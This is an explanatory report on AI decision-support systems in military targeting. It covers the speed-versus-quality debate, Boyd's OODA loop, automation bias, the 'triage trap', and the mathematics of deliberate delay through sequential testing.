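# Decision Speed, Decision Quality and Deliberate Delay in AI-Assisted Military Command

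## How a military decision is made and where AI enters

Military command is the work of deciding what armed forces will do and seeing that they do it. Its decisions range from a crew's choice to fire at an aircraft to a government's choice to go to war. Staffs of officers and analysts prepare most of these decisions by collecting reports, interpreting them, drawing up options and writing the orders. Since about 2020, armed forces have handed a growing share of that preparation to artificial intelligence (AI), which can do some of it in a small fraction of the time. Soldiers, officials and scholars disagree about whether the time saved makes states more secure, and much of the disagreement arises because they have different decisions in mind.

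### The levels of war

Armed forces sort their decisions into three levels, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* calls tactical, operational and strategic. Tactical commanders plan and carry out individual actions. Operational commanders plan whole campaigns, and can raise or lower a campaign's intensity by changing the number, type and location of tactical actions. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior officers set the objectives the fighting is supposed to serve.

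A ship's officer who sees an unidentified aircraft closing in has a tactical decision to make, usually within minutes, or within seconds if the threat is a missile. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recounts how the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* misread ambiguous signals under stress in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. Choosing which targets a coalition's aircraft will attack on a given day is an operational decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that US planners allow 72 hours of lead time for it. Whether to enter a war and on what terms to end it are strategic decisions, which a government may have days to make in a crisis and months otherwise.

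The match between level and time is loose, though. A head of government warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have only minutes to make the gravest strategic decision. The levels also overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that political necessity sometimes leads the people at the top to direct a single tactical action themselves, skipping the level in between. Tactical mistakes can also have strategic consequences, such as a diplomatic crisis caused by one bomb on the wrong building.

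### The targeting cycle

Most of the argument about AI and speed concerns the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American counterpart, has nearly the same six. Suppose NATO is at war and its analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds enemy ammunition.

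In the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, where member governments sit, approves "target sets", which are broad groups of related things the force may attack. The force commander then turns this political direction into objectives and guidance. A mistake in this phase is hard to repair later, because the force can hit everything it aims at and still be pursuing a badly chosen objective.

In the second phase, target development, intelligence staff locate the warehouse, establish what it does for the enemy and build a file on it. Operations staff then lead its validation. A board under the commander, with intelligence and legal officers present, checks that the sources are credible and that an attack would be lawful and serve the objectives. The warehouse may go on the list of valid targets, or on a restricted list that limits when or how anyone may attack it. If law or policy protects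 it, it goes on the no-strike list.

NATO divides positive identification into two components, function and location, and a staff can get either one wrong. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners had the right street address for the Yugoslav arms agency they meant to hit, but they marked the wrong place on the map, and the bombs hit that spot.

In phase three, specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian harm. Their estimate depends on who is in and around the building, which changes as people move. In phase four, the commander approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces to them. NATO sends "sensitive" targets, which exceed the commander's authority, for review at the strategic level or in national capitals. The cycle therefore already includes deliberate delays, and the evidence can become outdated during them.

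In phase five, air, land or naval units plan and carry out the attack. A crew can still identify the wrong building at this stage, as an American gunship crew did in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, when it fired on a hospital. Phase six is assessment. A photograph may show whether the warehouse is gone, but it takes longer to learn whether its loss has changed what the enemy does, and a staff in a hurry can mistake the number of destroyed buildings for progress.

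The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staffs plan attacks ahead of time. They use dynamic targeting for targets that turn up after the plan is set, such as a mobile missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Dynamic targeting normally takes place within the current 24 hours, and its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

- **Find and fix.** A sensor operator notices the launcher. Analysts pin down its position and estimate how long the chance to hit it will last.
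- **Track.** Surveillance crews keep it in view, to stay sure of what it is and to watch for civilians nearby. If they lose it for a moment, they may pick up the wrong vehicle afterwards.
- **Target.** Staff check the rules of engagement and the likely collateral damage, and whoever holds the authority to approve the attack gives or refuses final approval.
- **Engage, exploit, assess.** A crew fires while others watch the site. The staff then look for any opening the strike has created and decide whether to strike again.

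The checks resemble those for the warehouse, but the target may drive away while people are making them. NATO acknowledges that hitting a time-sensitive target may mean accepting more risk. Faster software is most tempting here because a correct decision is useless if it comes after the launcher has gone.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks it or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions. The software takes in and organises data of all kinds, generates insights for a particular user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people, and connects directly to existing systems so nobody has to retype data. An artillery officer at a large headquarters might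 see a prioritised list of likely threats and the units best able to engage each one. Once the officer has decided, the software can write and send the order.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines it as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switched that mode on. *Vincennes* also carried Aegis, but its crew used the system's information and made the decision to fire themselves. The same equipment can therefore count as autonomous or not, depending on whether a person or the system makes the decision to fire.

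This line matters legally in the United States, because the American directive does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume it leaves the human role intact. They have a point. An officer with a minute to check a ranked list may simply approve the top option, a tendency known as automation bias, and the human role is then mainly a formality. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because these systems can enter many steps of a decision and their exact role is not always easy to track, as an interviewee in Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* observes.

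The American rules are also changing. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which describes the order, discusses treating a whole "kill chain" (the linked steps from detection to strike) as a weapon system. Much decision support would then count as weaponry. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues only for tightening the existing terms, because people routinely confuse them.

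### Which steps AI shortens

The best-known measurement comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which began experimenting with Palantir's decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, in August 2020. The first test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022 the corps could do targeting work with 20 people using Maven that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures staffing, not how often the targets were the right ones, and some of the difference may come from two decades of better sensors and communications.

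AI saves time on handling information. Software can sort sensor reports, match a new image against old ones, rank targets against the commander's priorities and draft several plans in the time a staff would need for one. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) argues in general terms that software can now retrieve and compare information and draft alternative courses of action far faster than unaided people, but insists that judgement is a different matter. According to *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders especially want this help at the operational level, where they must combine a lot of information quickly.

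Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten the 72-hour air planning cycle, though the tools they propose do not exist yet. They expect building the software to be easier than the bureaucratic problem of getting the data. Individual units keep much of it in slides and home-made spreadsheets that no central system can read.

Other delays are physical, such as the time needed to refuel aircraft, let crews sleep and deliver ammunition. Artillery units that find targets faster also run out of shells faster, and then they have to wait for trucks to bring more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would also use AI to plan resupply, which should help, but the trucks still take time to arrive.

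Software can give ministers options, but the ministers still have to agree among themselves and with their allies about what they want and what they will risk for it. A headquarters also cannot speed up its opponent, who needs time to notice a signal, consult and reply. The time saved therefore comes mostly from the middle of the process, between the political guidance and the enemy's response, and a staff can now produce targets faster than a government can reconsider the aims that justified them.

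### How widely armed forces use these systems in late 2026

Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber) held licences for it. Media reports describe it as central to the pace of the US strikes on Iran in 2026. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone, satellite and other sensor data. Its developers have updated it within days while units were fighting. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets. India fielded an AI-powered air-defence network, Akashteer, in 2024, before fully writing the procedures for it, as Kreps notes. China is experimenting with tactical and strategic tools.

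In April 2025, Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO's operational headquarters would start using Maven within 30 days. In August, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Stavanger, Norway, began training its own staff on what it described as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. By March 2026 the software was running at the joint headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, and Janes (2026) reported that the joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, would follow in April or May.

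*NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) reports that the system reached that status on June 22, 2026, and has been cleared to run on NATO's classified network. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes the American colonel in charge as saying that the authorisation covers both exercises and real missions. The remaining subordinate headquarters will follow. About 550 people have used the system at the Joint Warfare Centre.

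These milestones describe software and permissions, but not how much commanders rely on the output, which probably varies a good deal. According to Kreps, NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. Given the same information, one ally might fire on the software's recommendation while another waits for a person to review it.

### The dispute

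One side argues that a faster force makes a state safer, because it can stop an attack early and a rival who knows this may never attack. *Building Operational Advantage* (2026), from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, ties NATO's advantage to delivering effects "faster and at scale". This view draws on an older idea that many officers know as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which holds that whoever completes the sequence sooner leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

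The other side holds that commanders and governments should slow some decisions on purpose. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that without disciplined oversight AI may accelerate crises and leave fewer chances to calm them, and wants a person to verify any lethal action, which takes time. Some critics of haste go further and want deliberate delay, a planned wait before acting so that a government can learn more, talk to its adversary or keep its options open.

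Almost no one wants the response to an incoming missile to wait for a committee, or wants software to rush a declaration of war. The two sides disagree about the decisions in between, such as a strike that an officer can approve in a minute but that a government might have wanted a day to consider.

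## Decision speed and the argument that faster wins

People who say that speed wins may mean any of four things. Adoption speed is how quickly armed forces buy new software and start using it, which usually takes months or years. Processing speed is how quickly a machine turns data into output, often in seconds. Decision speed is the time from receiving information to committing to an action, and in most systems a person still makes that commitment. Tempo is how quickly a force decides and acts compared with its opponent, so a headquarters that becomes twice as fast gains no tempo if the enemy does too.

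Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A headquarters could install the newest model within a month, rank a thousand targets in a minute, and then wait three days because allied ministers disagree about which to strike. A battalion commander with a paper map and a good radio operator might keep up a higher tempo.

### Boyd's loop

Most versions of the argument that faster wins go back to John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who spent his retirement building a long set of briefings on why people win and lose. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of the slides, starts from air combat. Boyd concluded from tests in which two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, flew against each other that the pilot who can switch from one manoeuvre to another sooner will win. Switching sooner isn't the same as flying faster, and Boyd wanted a fighter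 that could lose energy quickly as well as gain it, so that its pilot could brake hard and make a pursuer overshoot.

Boyd then generalised from pilots to armies. A commander observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then observes the results. A company commander might see dust on a road, take it for a retreating column, pick a place for an ambush and move there. If the column has turned off by then, the ambush is based on a situation that no longer exists. After this has happened several times, the commander stops trusting any assessment of the battle, and the company starts to lose cohesion. Boyd therefore advised operating at a faster tempo than the enemy or, "better yet", getting inside the enemy's loop, so that the enemy's latest conclusions keep turning out to be wrong.

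Boyd wanted a force to compress its own time and stretch out the enemy's. It can do the second without speeding up its own decisions, by using decoys, concealing itself and cutting the enemy's communications.

In the briefings, Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He traced it to genetic heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding circumstances. A commander who has misread the situation can go through the loop quickly and be wrong every time. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) treats each decision as a hypothesis and each action as a test of it. It warns that when orientation is flawed, faster processing may only produce a bad decision sooner, and compares such a commander to a dancer who has lost balance and needs to stop and recover the beat.

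Boyd's slides also allow for committing late. He quotes Bourcet, an eighteenth-century French theorist who wanted every plan to have several branches, so that the general could switch to the second or third before the enemy had time to think about it. Boyd also describes Napoleon preparing variations of a plan to match the enemy's likely moves, then sending out spies and cavalry to find out which move the enemy was making. In both cases the scouting and the final move are fast, but the general waits to choose a branch until he has information to base the choice on. Decision speed, measured in clock time, may therefore be quite low even though the enemy still feels rushed.

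Boyd also expected different levels of command to run at different rates. The more events a commander has to consider, the longer the loop takes, so platoons should work at a fast rhythm within the slower rhythm of the campaign. Boyd thought German armoured forces managed this in the Second World War by giving junior commanders wide freedom within a shared plan. Without harmony between the levels, in Boyd's account, rapid action produces confusion and eventually chaos in one's own force.

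### The popular version

Brown's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025) collects transcripts of Boyd's talks. In its introduction, the strategist Frans Osinga describes how Boyd's theory shrank to "rapid OODA looping", the idea that whoever completes the loop sooner wins. That idea had become American policy by 1996, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2010* promised that US forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance". Osinga thinks Boyd's real theme was adaptability and points out that Boyd never drew the neat four-step circle that now stands for the theory. In *Shaping and Adapting* (2015), Tremblay, a Marine Corps officer, complains that the simplified version puts absolute speed and efficiency ahead of relative speed and effectiveness.

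Boyd's defenders overstate this a little, because he did repeatedly tell audiences to be faster than the enemy. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, whose author helped with some of the later sketches, Boyd was still describing a simple step-by-step sequence in 1989, and the more complicated diagram came only in the 1990s. The popular version is still a selective reading of the briefings that mostly leaves out orientation.

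The argument that faster wins can overlook the time spent preparing. In *The Long Slow OODA Loop*, Lenane (2015), a car-parts executive, describes loops in which observation and orientation take years. His example is the Mongol general Subutai, who reportedly placed agents in cities up to ten years before attacking them. The business essay is of little use as military history, but it does separate preparation from decision. A general who has studied a city for a decade can decide to attack it in an afternoon, but that decision isn't comparable with one made just as quickly by a general who first heard of the city that morning.

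### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from the secretary, Pete Hegseth. It was one of three the department issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that speed therefore wins.

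The rest of the paragraph is mainly about adoption and learning. Hegseth wants leaders to "weaponize learning speed" and to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive. The department's chief digital and AI office must set measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven flagship projects and report on them every month. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth orders that the latest commercial models be ready for use within 30 days of public release and gives officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data. He also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

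Hegseth used the slogan again in a speech at SpaceX three days later. Lopez quotes him in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates", and Hegseth's next sentence is about deployment measures. Hegseth does not tell commanders to approve strikes sooner anywhere in the "Speed Wins" paragraph.

The distinction isn't entirely clear, though. "Operational cycle-time" could well cover the targeting cycle, and one of the seven projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for everything from battle management to "kill chain execution". In the press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Department of War officials promise "decision superiority", which, like its near-synonym "decision advantage", means being able to decide better and sooner than an opponent. The same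 release quotes the under secretary Emil Michael: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Michael goes straight on to talk about matching the pace of the AI industry, although the quoted sentence sounds like a claim about combat.

Adoption speed can still change how well commanders decide. Hegseth tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean the fit between what a system does and what people intend it to do. An office with 30 days to field a model has little time to find out which targets the model tends to misrank. But the old model also has faults, and soldiers using it may discover them sooner than a laboratory would. Hegseth also asks for feedback from operators within days, which is closer to Boyd's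 interest in adaptation than the slogan is.

### Chinese writing on tempo

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want much the same thing. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of public procurement requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, and found that the PLA wants to collect and combine more data to speed up decisions and make operations more precise. The requests are evidence of what the PLA wants, not of what works. An article of January 27, 2026, in the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, also called for redesigning command and control to make it faster and more adaptable, according to Chinascope's summary.

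Writers in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, have insisted for years that machines may sort data, draft options and save time but cannot replace commanders, as Lim (2026) recounts in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim doubts that the newspaper can keep that promise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes another *PLA Daily* article, which treats the faster tempo of modern war partly as a burden on China's own units. The article recommends realistic training so that staff grasp a commander's intent promptly, which is very similar to what Boyd wanted from shared experience.

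The war in Iran seems to have strengthened the case for hurrying. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a *PLA Daily* commentary cited the US-Israeli campaign as a sign that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

### The argument in four premises

Advocates of speed rarely write out the whole argument. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, for example, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to prove decisive, which is a claim about military competition. To get from there to a safer state takes something like this:

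1. A force that acts faster than its enemy disrupts the enemy's response.
2. AI supplies that speed.
3. The quality of decisions does not fall far enough to cancel the benefit.
4. The gains on the battlefield last.

If all four hold, a state that uses AI to decide faster becomes more secure. If any one fails, the state may still win battles, but it won't necessarily become more secure.

The claim that speed disrupts the enemy has the most historical examples behind it. Boyd's include the German breakthrough in France in 1940, American Sabres against MiG-15s over Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. Speed can work even if the enemy doesn't collapse. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* argues that doubt alone slows an opponent's orientation and worsens the resulting decisions.

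But Boyd chose these cases from secondary histories and never tested the idea against cases that might have refuted it. Osinga, who admires the work, lists this among the standard criticisms in Brown's collection. Another criticism is that speed matters relatively little at the strategic level and in long insurgencies. For example, guerrillas who are willing to wait out an occupation lose little when the occupier decides in minutes instead of hours.

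Boyd's idea of disruption raises a further difficulty. He wanted the enemy to "over and under react" to moves that looked both menacing and ambiguous. This is useful in battle, where a confused general may let the attackers through or waste reserves on a feint. In a crisis between nuclear powers, however, an overreaction is roughly the outcome everyone is trying to avoid, and it can give both governments a reason to strike first. The premise is plausible for a war already under way against an enemy who has to respond quickly, but it shouldn't be applied to a crisis without further argument.

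### A 100-minute cycle

How much AI speeds up a strike depends on how much of the time goes to steps it can shorten. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes from the first sensor report to the weapon's arrival. Analysts spend 40 minutes identifying the target, a commander and a legal adviser spend 20 on approval, and the aircraft takes 40 to get there. If software cuts the analysis to 1 minute, the strike still takes 61 minutes.

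| Version of the cycle | Analysis | Approval | Movement | Total | Approval's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40 min | 20 min | 40 min | 100 min | 20% |
| Faster analysis | 1 min | 20 min | 40 min | 61 min | 33% |
| Faster analysis and approval | 1 min | 1 min | 40 min | 42 min | 2% |

The analysis is now 40 times faster, but the whole cycle is only about 1.6 times faster because the other 60 minutes are unchanged. The commander's review takes as long as before, but its share of the cycle has risen from a fifth to a third. Movement takes twice as long as the review, but software can't shorten the flight, so human review becomes the next thing to cut. Cutting it to 1 minute brings the total down to 42 minutes.

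The number of targets adds to the pressure. If the software proposes one target a minute and each review takes 20 minutes, one reviewer clears three targets an hour while 60 arrive. The headquarters then needs 20 reviewers, a much shorter list, or reviews that last a minute. Shortening the reviews is the easiest option because it requires no extra reviewers, keeps every target on the list, and can happen without an announced change of policy.

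Still, for many air strikes, scheduling can remove part of the conflict between speed and review. If the aircraft can take off during the review and the commander can call it back, the 20-minute review can happen during the flight. The cycle then takes 41 minutes with the full review, one minute less than the version that nearly eliminates it. This wastes fuel whenever the commander refuses the strike, and refusing may be harder when the crew is almost there. It also fails when a gun is already in range, because there is no flight during which to conduct the review.

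AI speeds up decisions, but by less than the processing figures suggest, and it gives a side an advantage in tempo only while the other side is slower. If the PLA also cuts its cycle from 100 minutes to 61, neither side gains on the other, and each has 39 fewer minutes to notice a mistake or receive a message.

### The triage trap

Faster decisions are usually less accurate, by an amount that varies with the task. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software can also damage a decision before the commander takes part in it. Talbert contrasts this with automation bias, where the commander can at least see the targets that the machine ranked lower. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the other targets and the option not to strike, and the commander approves the only target shown. Training commanders to be sceptical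 doesn't help much, because they can't question the omission of an option they have never seen.

Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises a related argument by the scholars Elise Annett and James Giordano that AI systems determine which data count as valuable and which options reach commanders as "actionable". In Boyd's terms, the software has taken over part of orientation, the step he thought mattered most.

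Talbert's evidence is suggestive at best. It includes the 2003 incidents in which Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and contested press reports about Israel's Lavender system. Talbert admits that the Patriot crews could see the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight, which makes theirs a case of automation bias.

The most useful example comes from a training exercise in which Talbert played on the enemy side. That team's software was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a role-player left by a side exit in a simple disguise, head lowered. The software ranked that camera's feed below others with higher-confidence matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk, but had reason to look only because data from another sensor suggested that the person had left the building.

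Staffs have always filtered options for generals, and Talbert agrees that the pattern is old. But a general can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, and may get a useful answer. An opponent who learns what one program tends to rank highly can also exploit the same weakness at every headquarters that runs it. Talbert cites open-source accounts of PLA exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side fired at decoys and lost about half its force. Faster targeting would have made that side use up its ammunition on the decoys sooner.

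More time alone doesn't solve this. A commander who looks at a single highlighted building for an hour is hardly better placed than one who looks for a minute, unless the extra time goes into finding alternatives. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses, other targets or explicit uncertainty, even when that slows decisions.

Defenders of speed reply that a slow force may lose before it can deliberate. Talbert concedes much of this. He writes that against a comparable enemy "slow can be dead", and he would let machines act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms. A ship's captain with 90 seconds before impact gains nothing from a full set of options if there is no time to read them.

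The reply also applies beyond missile defence. A force that loses its radars, airfields and headquarters on the first day has lost the means to deliberate, and an enemy launcher preparing to fire may justify a hurried attack as well as a hurried defence. But the reply holds only where waiting would destroy the chance to act, and a target such as an ammunition warehouse will usually still be there the next day.

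Talbert would keep the slow steps for deliberate and strategic strikes, where escalation, attribution and legality matter most. That seems right, although a commander under fire won't always know until afterwards which kind of decision it was. The premise that decision quality holds up at speed is probably sound enough when the target is unmistakable and the threat immediate. It is weakest when the enemy is trying to deceive the software, as a capable enemy will.

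### How long the gains last

Boyd's own history contains a counterexample to the claim that battlefield gains last. In the German offensives of 1918, small assault squads slipped through gaps in the Allied trenches instead of attacking in lines. Boyd judged that this succeeded at first, up to the level of the battalion, but ultimately failed at the level of the corps and the army. The squads were exhausted and had outrun their supplies, and commanders had no communications mobile enough to find out quickly where the attack was succeeding. Ludendorff, the general in charge, sent reserves to where resistance had hardened. The defenders also learned to fall back and then strike the attackers from the flanks.

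AI could have helped with some of this. Better communications would have shown Ludendorff where the gaps were, and planning software might have got more shells to the right places. But AI would have done much less for the exhausted squads, or for a general determined to keep reinforcing failing attacks.

The German campaign of 1940 seems to be better evidence for the premise, because France asked for an armistice after about six weeks and the occupation lasted four years. But Germany still lost the war, despite its fast armoured divisions, because it decided to attack the Soviet Union and declare war on the United States.

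## Decision quality and when waiting improves it

Decision quality is how well a choice fits the evidence, options and aims at the time someone makes it, whatever its outcome. A government needs a standard like this because it has to decide before it knows the result. In hindsight, Germany should not have attacked the Soviet Union, but its government did not know how the war would end when it made that decision.

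### Process and outcome

An officer who decides well about the suspected ammunition warehouse looks at the evidence available in time, including any that contradicts the suspicion, and considers an alternative, such as bombing the road that trucks use to reach it or leaving the warehouse alone. The officer orders a strike only if it would serve the aims of the campaign, and not mainly because software has put the building at the top of a list. The officer's confidence is also calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such judgements turn out to be right.

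Suppose the officer does all of this. Two independent sources agree, a drone watches for a day without seeing any civilians, and the bomb kills a family that had been hiding in the cellar for a week. The outcome is terrible, but the decision may still have been good. Another officer who skips every check has decided badly, even if the bomb happens to hit a building full of shells.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, described a medical case to 692 people. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that will relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The operation would add about 3.8 years to his life on average, given a 92% chance of gaining five years and an 8% chance of losing ten, so operating seems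 reasonable. The researchers told some participants that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. When a physician had made the choice, participants rated the decision, on a scale from −3 to 3, at an average of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who thought that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision lower when the operation failed.

An army that judges officers only by results will promote some who were merely lucky, and they will then have little reason to start checking before they decide. Results are still useful for judging officers across many decisions. If a general gives one attack a 70% chance of success and it fails, the failure doesn't show whether the general misjudged the odds or was unlucky, but if only a third of many such attacks succeed, the general is overconfident.

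*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a test of nearly 2,000 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that various statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. Statements they thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement. Of the participants, 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

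These were quick answers to a survey, not real intelligence work. The article also cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and found them *under*confident. The two studies also differed in their participants and questions, so comparing them can't show that slower, more careful work cures overconfidence. The survey does suggest that officials who have only their first impressions to go on will tend to believe a false alarm.

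Armed forces seldom measure any of this in the field. Even Annett, who advocates faster decisions, wants the Department of War to develop measures of decision quality and of how well commanders can control escalation.

### Deliberate delay, hesitation, indecision and restraint

A deliberate delay is planned, so the person who orders it can usually say what the wait is for and when it will end. For example, a commander may postpone deciding whether to strike a building until a drone has flown over it at six in the morning.

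Hesitation is an unplanned pause, often caused by stress or doubt, and indecision is a failure to choose at all. A government may describe its indecision as patience, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference for weeks. One test is to ask the ministers what news would make them act. If none of them can answer, the delay is probably indecision.

Restraint means choosing less force than one could use, with or without a delay. A president could show restraint within an hour of an attack by bombing one empty airfield in response, or could prepare for three weeks and then show none by destroying the enemy's whole air force. People arguing from history can easily confuse restraint with delay, because when a government took its time and then responded mildly, the mildness alone may have calmed the crisis.

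### Waiting for evidence

During the Second World War, the statisticians George Barnard and Abraham Wald worked out, for a simple case, how much waiting improves accuracy. They independently developed sequential testing, a method for deciding as soon as the evidence is good enough. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out the theory and relates it to experiments on people and monkeys.

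A radar operator has to decide whether an object is a missile or an aircraft, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Each new reading is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If a reading is three times as probable for a missile, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and a second such reading makes them 9:1. Taking logarithms lets the operator add instead of multiply, and keep a running total called the log-odds. The total starts at zero, rises with readings that favour a missile and falls with readings that favour an aircraft. Because the readings are noisy, it fluctuates a good deal.

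The operator picks a threshold, k, in advance. When the total reaches k, the operator decides that the object is a missile. When it reaches −k, the operator decides that it's an aircraft. Anywhere in between, the operator keeps watching. If the evidence moves the total towards the truth at an average rate of m per minute, then:

- the chance of an error is 1/(1 + e^k)
- the mean time to a decision is (k/m) · tanh(k/2)

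The tanh term equals one minus twice the error rate, as *Hunchback promoters can readout morphogenetic positional information in less than a minute* (2019) notes. That biology paper uses the same mathematics to describe how genes respond to chemical signals. For a careful decision, where errors are rare, the term is close to 1 and the mean time is therefore close to k/m.

For an error rate of 10%, the operator needs a threshold of about 2.20 and takes 1.76/m minutes on average. An error rate of 1% needs a threshold of about 4.60 and takes 4.50/m minutes, about 2.6 times as long. Cutting the error rate tenfold again, to 0.1%, lengthens the average time by only about 50%. The table shows the times when evidence arrives at a rate of 1 per minute and when it arrives four times as fast.

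| Error rate | Threshold k | Mean time, m = 1 | Mean time, m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.76 min | 0.44 min |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.50 min | 1.13 min |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.89 min | 1.72 min |

In the m = 4 column, software sorts sensor data so well that useful evidence reaches the operator four times as quickly, which is roughly what an enthusiast for military AI would hope for. The operator can then either cut the error rate from 10% to 0.1% without taking longer to decide, or keep the 10% error rate and decide in 26 seconds.

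Faster evidence therefore improves the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but somebody still has to choose how to balance the two. As Bogacz and colleagues point out, the theory doesn't specify the threshold. A force that cares mainly about tempo will tend to use the whole improvement to decide faster, which leaves its error rate unchanged, so making four times as many decisions would mean making four times as many mistakes.

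Sequential testing is optimal in that it needs the fewest observations on average among all methods with the same error rate. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, distinguish people who must answer at a set time from people who answer when they have seen enough. If an organisation makes every operator wait exactly 4.50 minutes (with m = 1) and then pick the likelier hypothesis, operators will be wrong about 6.7% of the time, according to the formula that Bogacz and colleagues give for this situation. Operators who stop when the evidence is sufficient take the same time on average but are wrong only 1% of the time. A fixed wait would have to last about 10.8 minutes to reach 1%, because it gives easy cases more time than they need and hard cases too little.

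A fixed delay has the advantage that everyone knows when it will end. An operator who waits for sufficient evidence will occasionally wait a very long time, and an incoming missile may strike before the operator decides.

If no new evidence is coming in, m is zero and the total never moves. Waiting then gains nothing, at least in this model, which assumes the operator has already made full use of the old evidence. A real staff may still benefit from spending an hour rereading a report it had misunderstood. But a staff can also mistake old evidence for new, for example by counting one informant's story three times because three agencies passed it on.

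The same problem affects groups. Srivastava and Leonard find that when people share their evidence and set a high threshold, the error rate falls exponentially with group size while the average decision time hardly changes. They assume that the random errors in each person's evidence are independent. Ten analysts who all look at one program's ranking share any errors in it, so their evidence is closer to that of one analyst than of ten independent ones.

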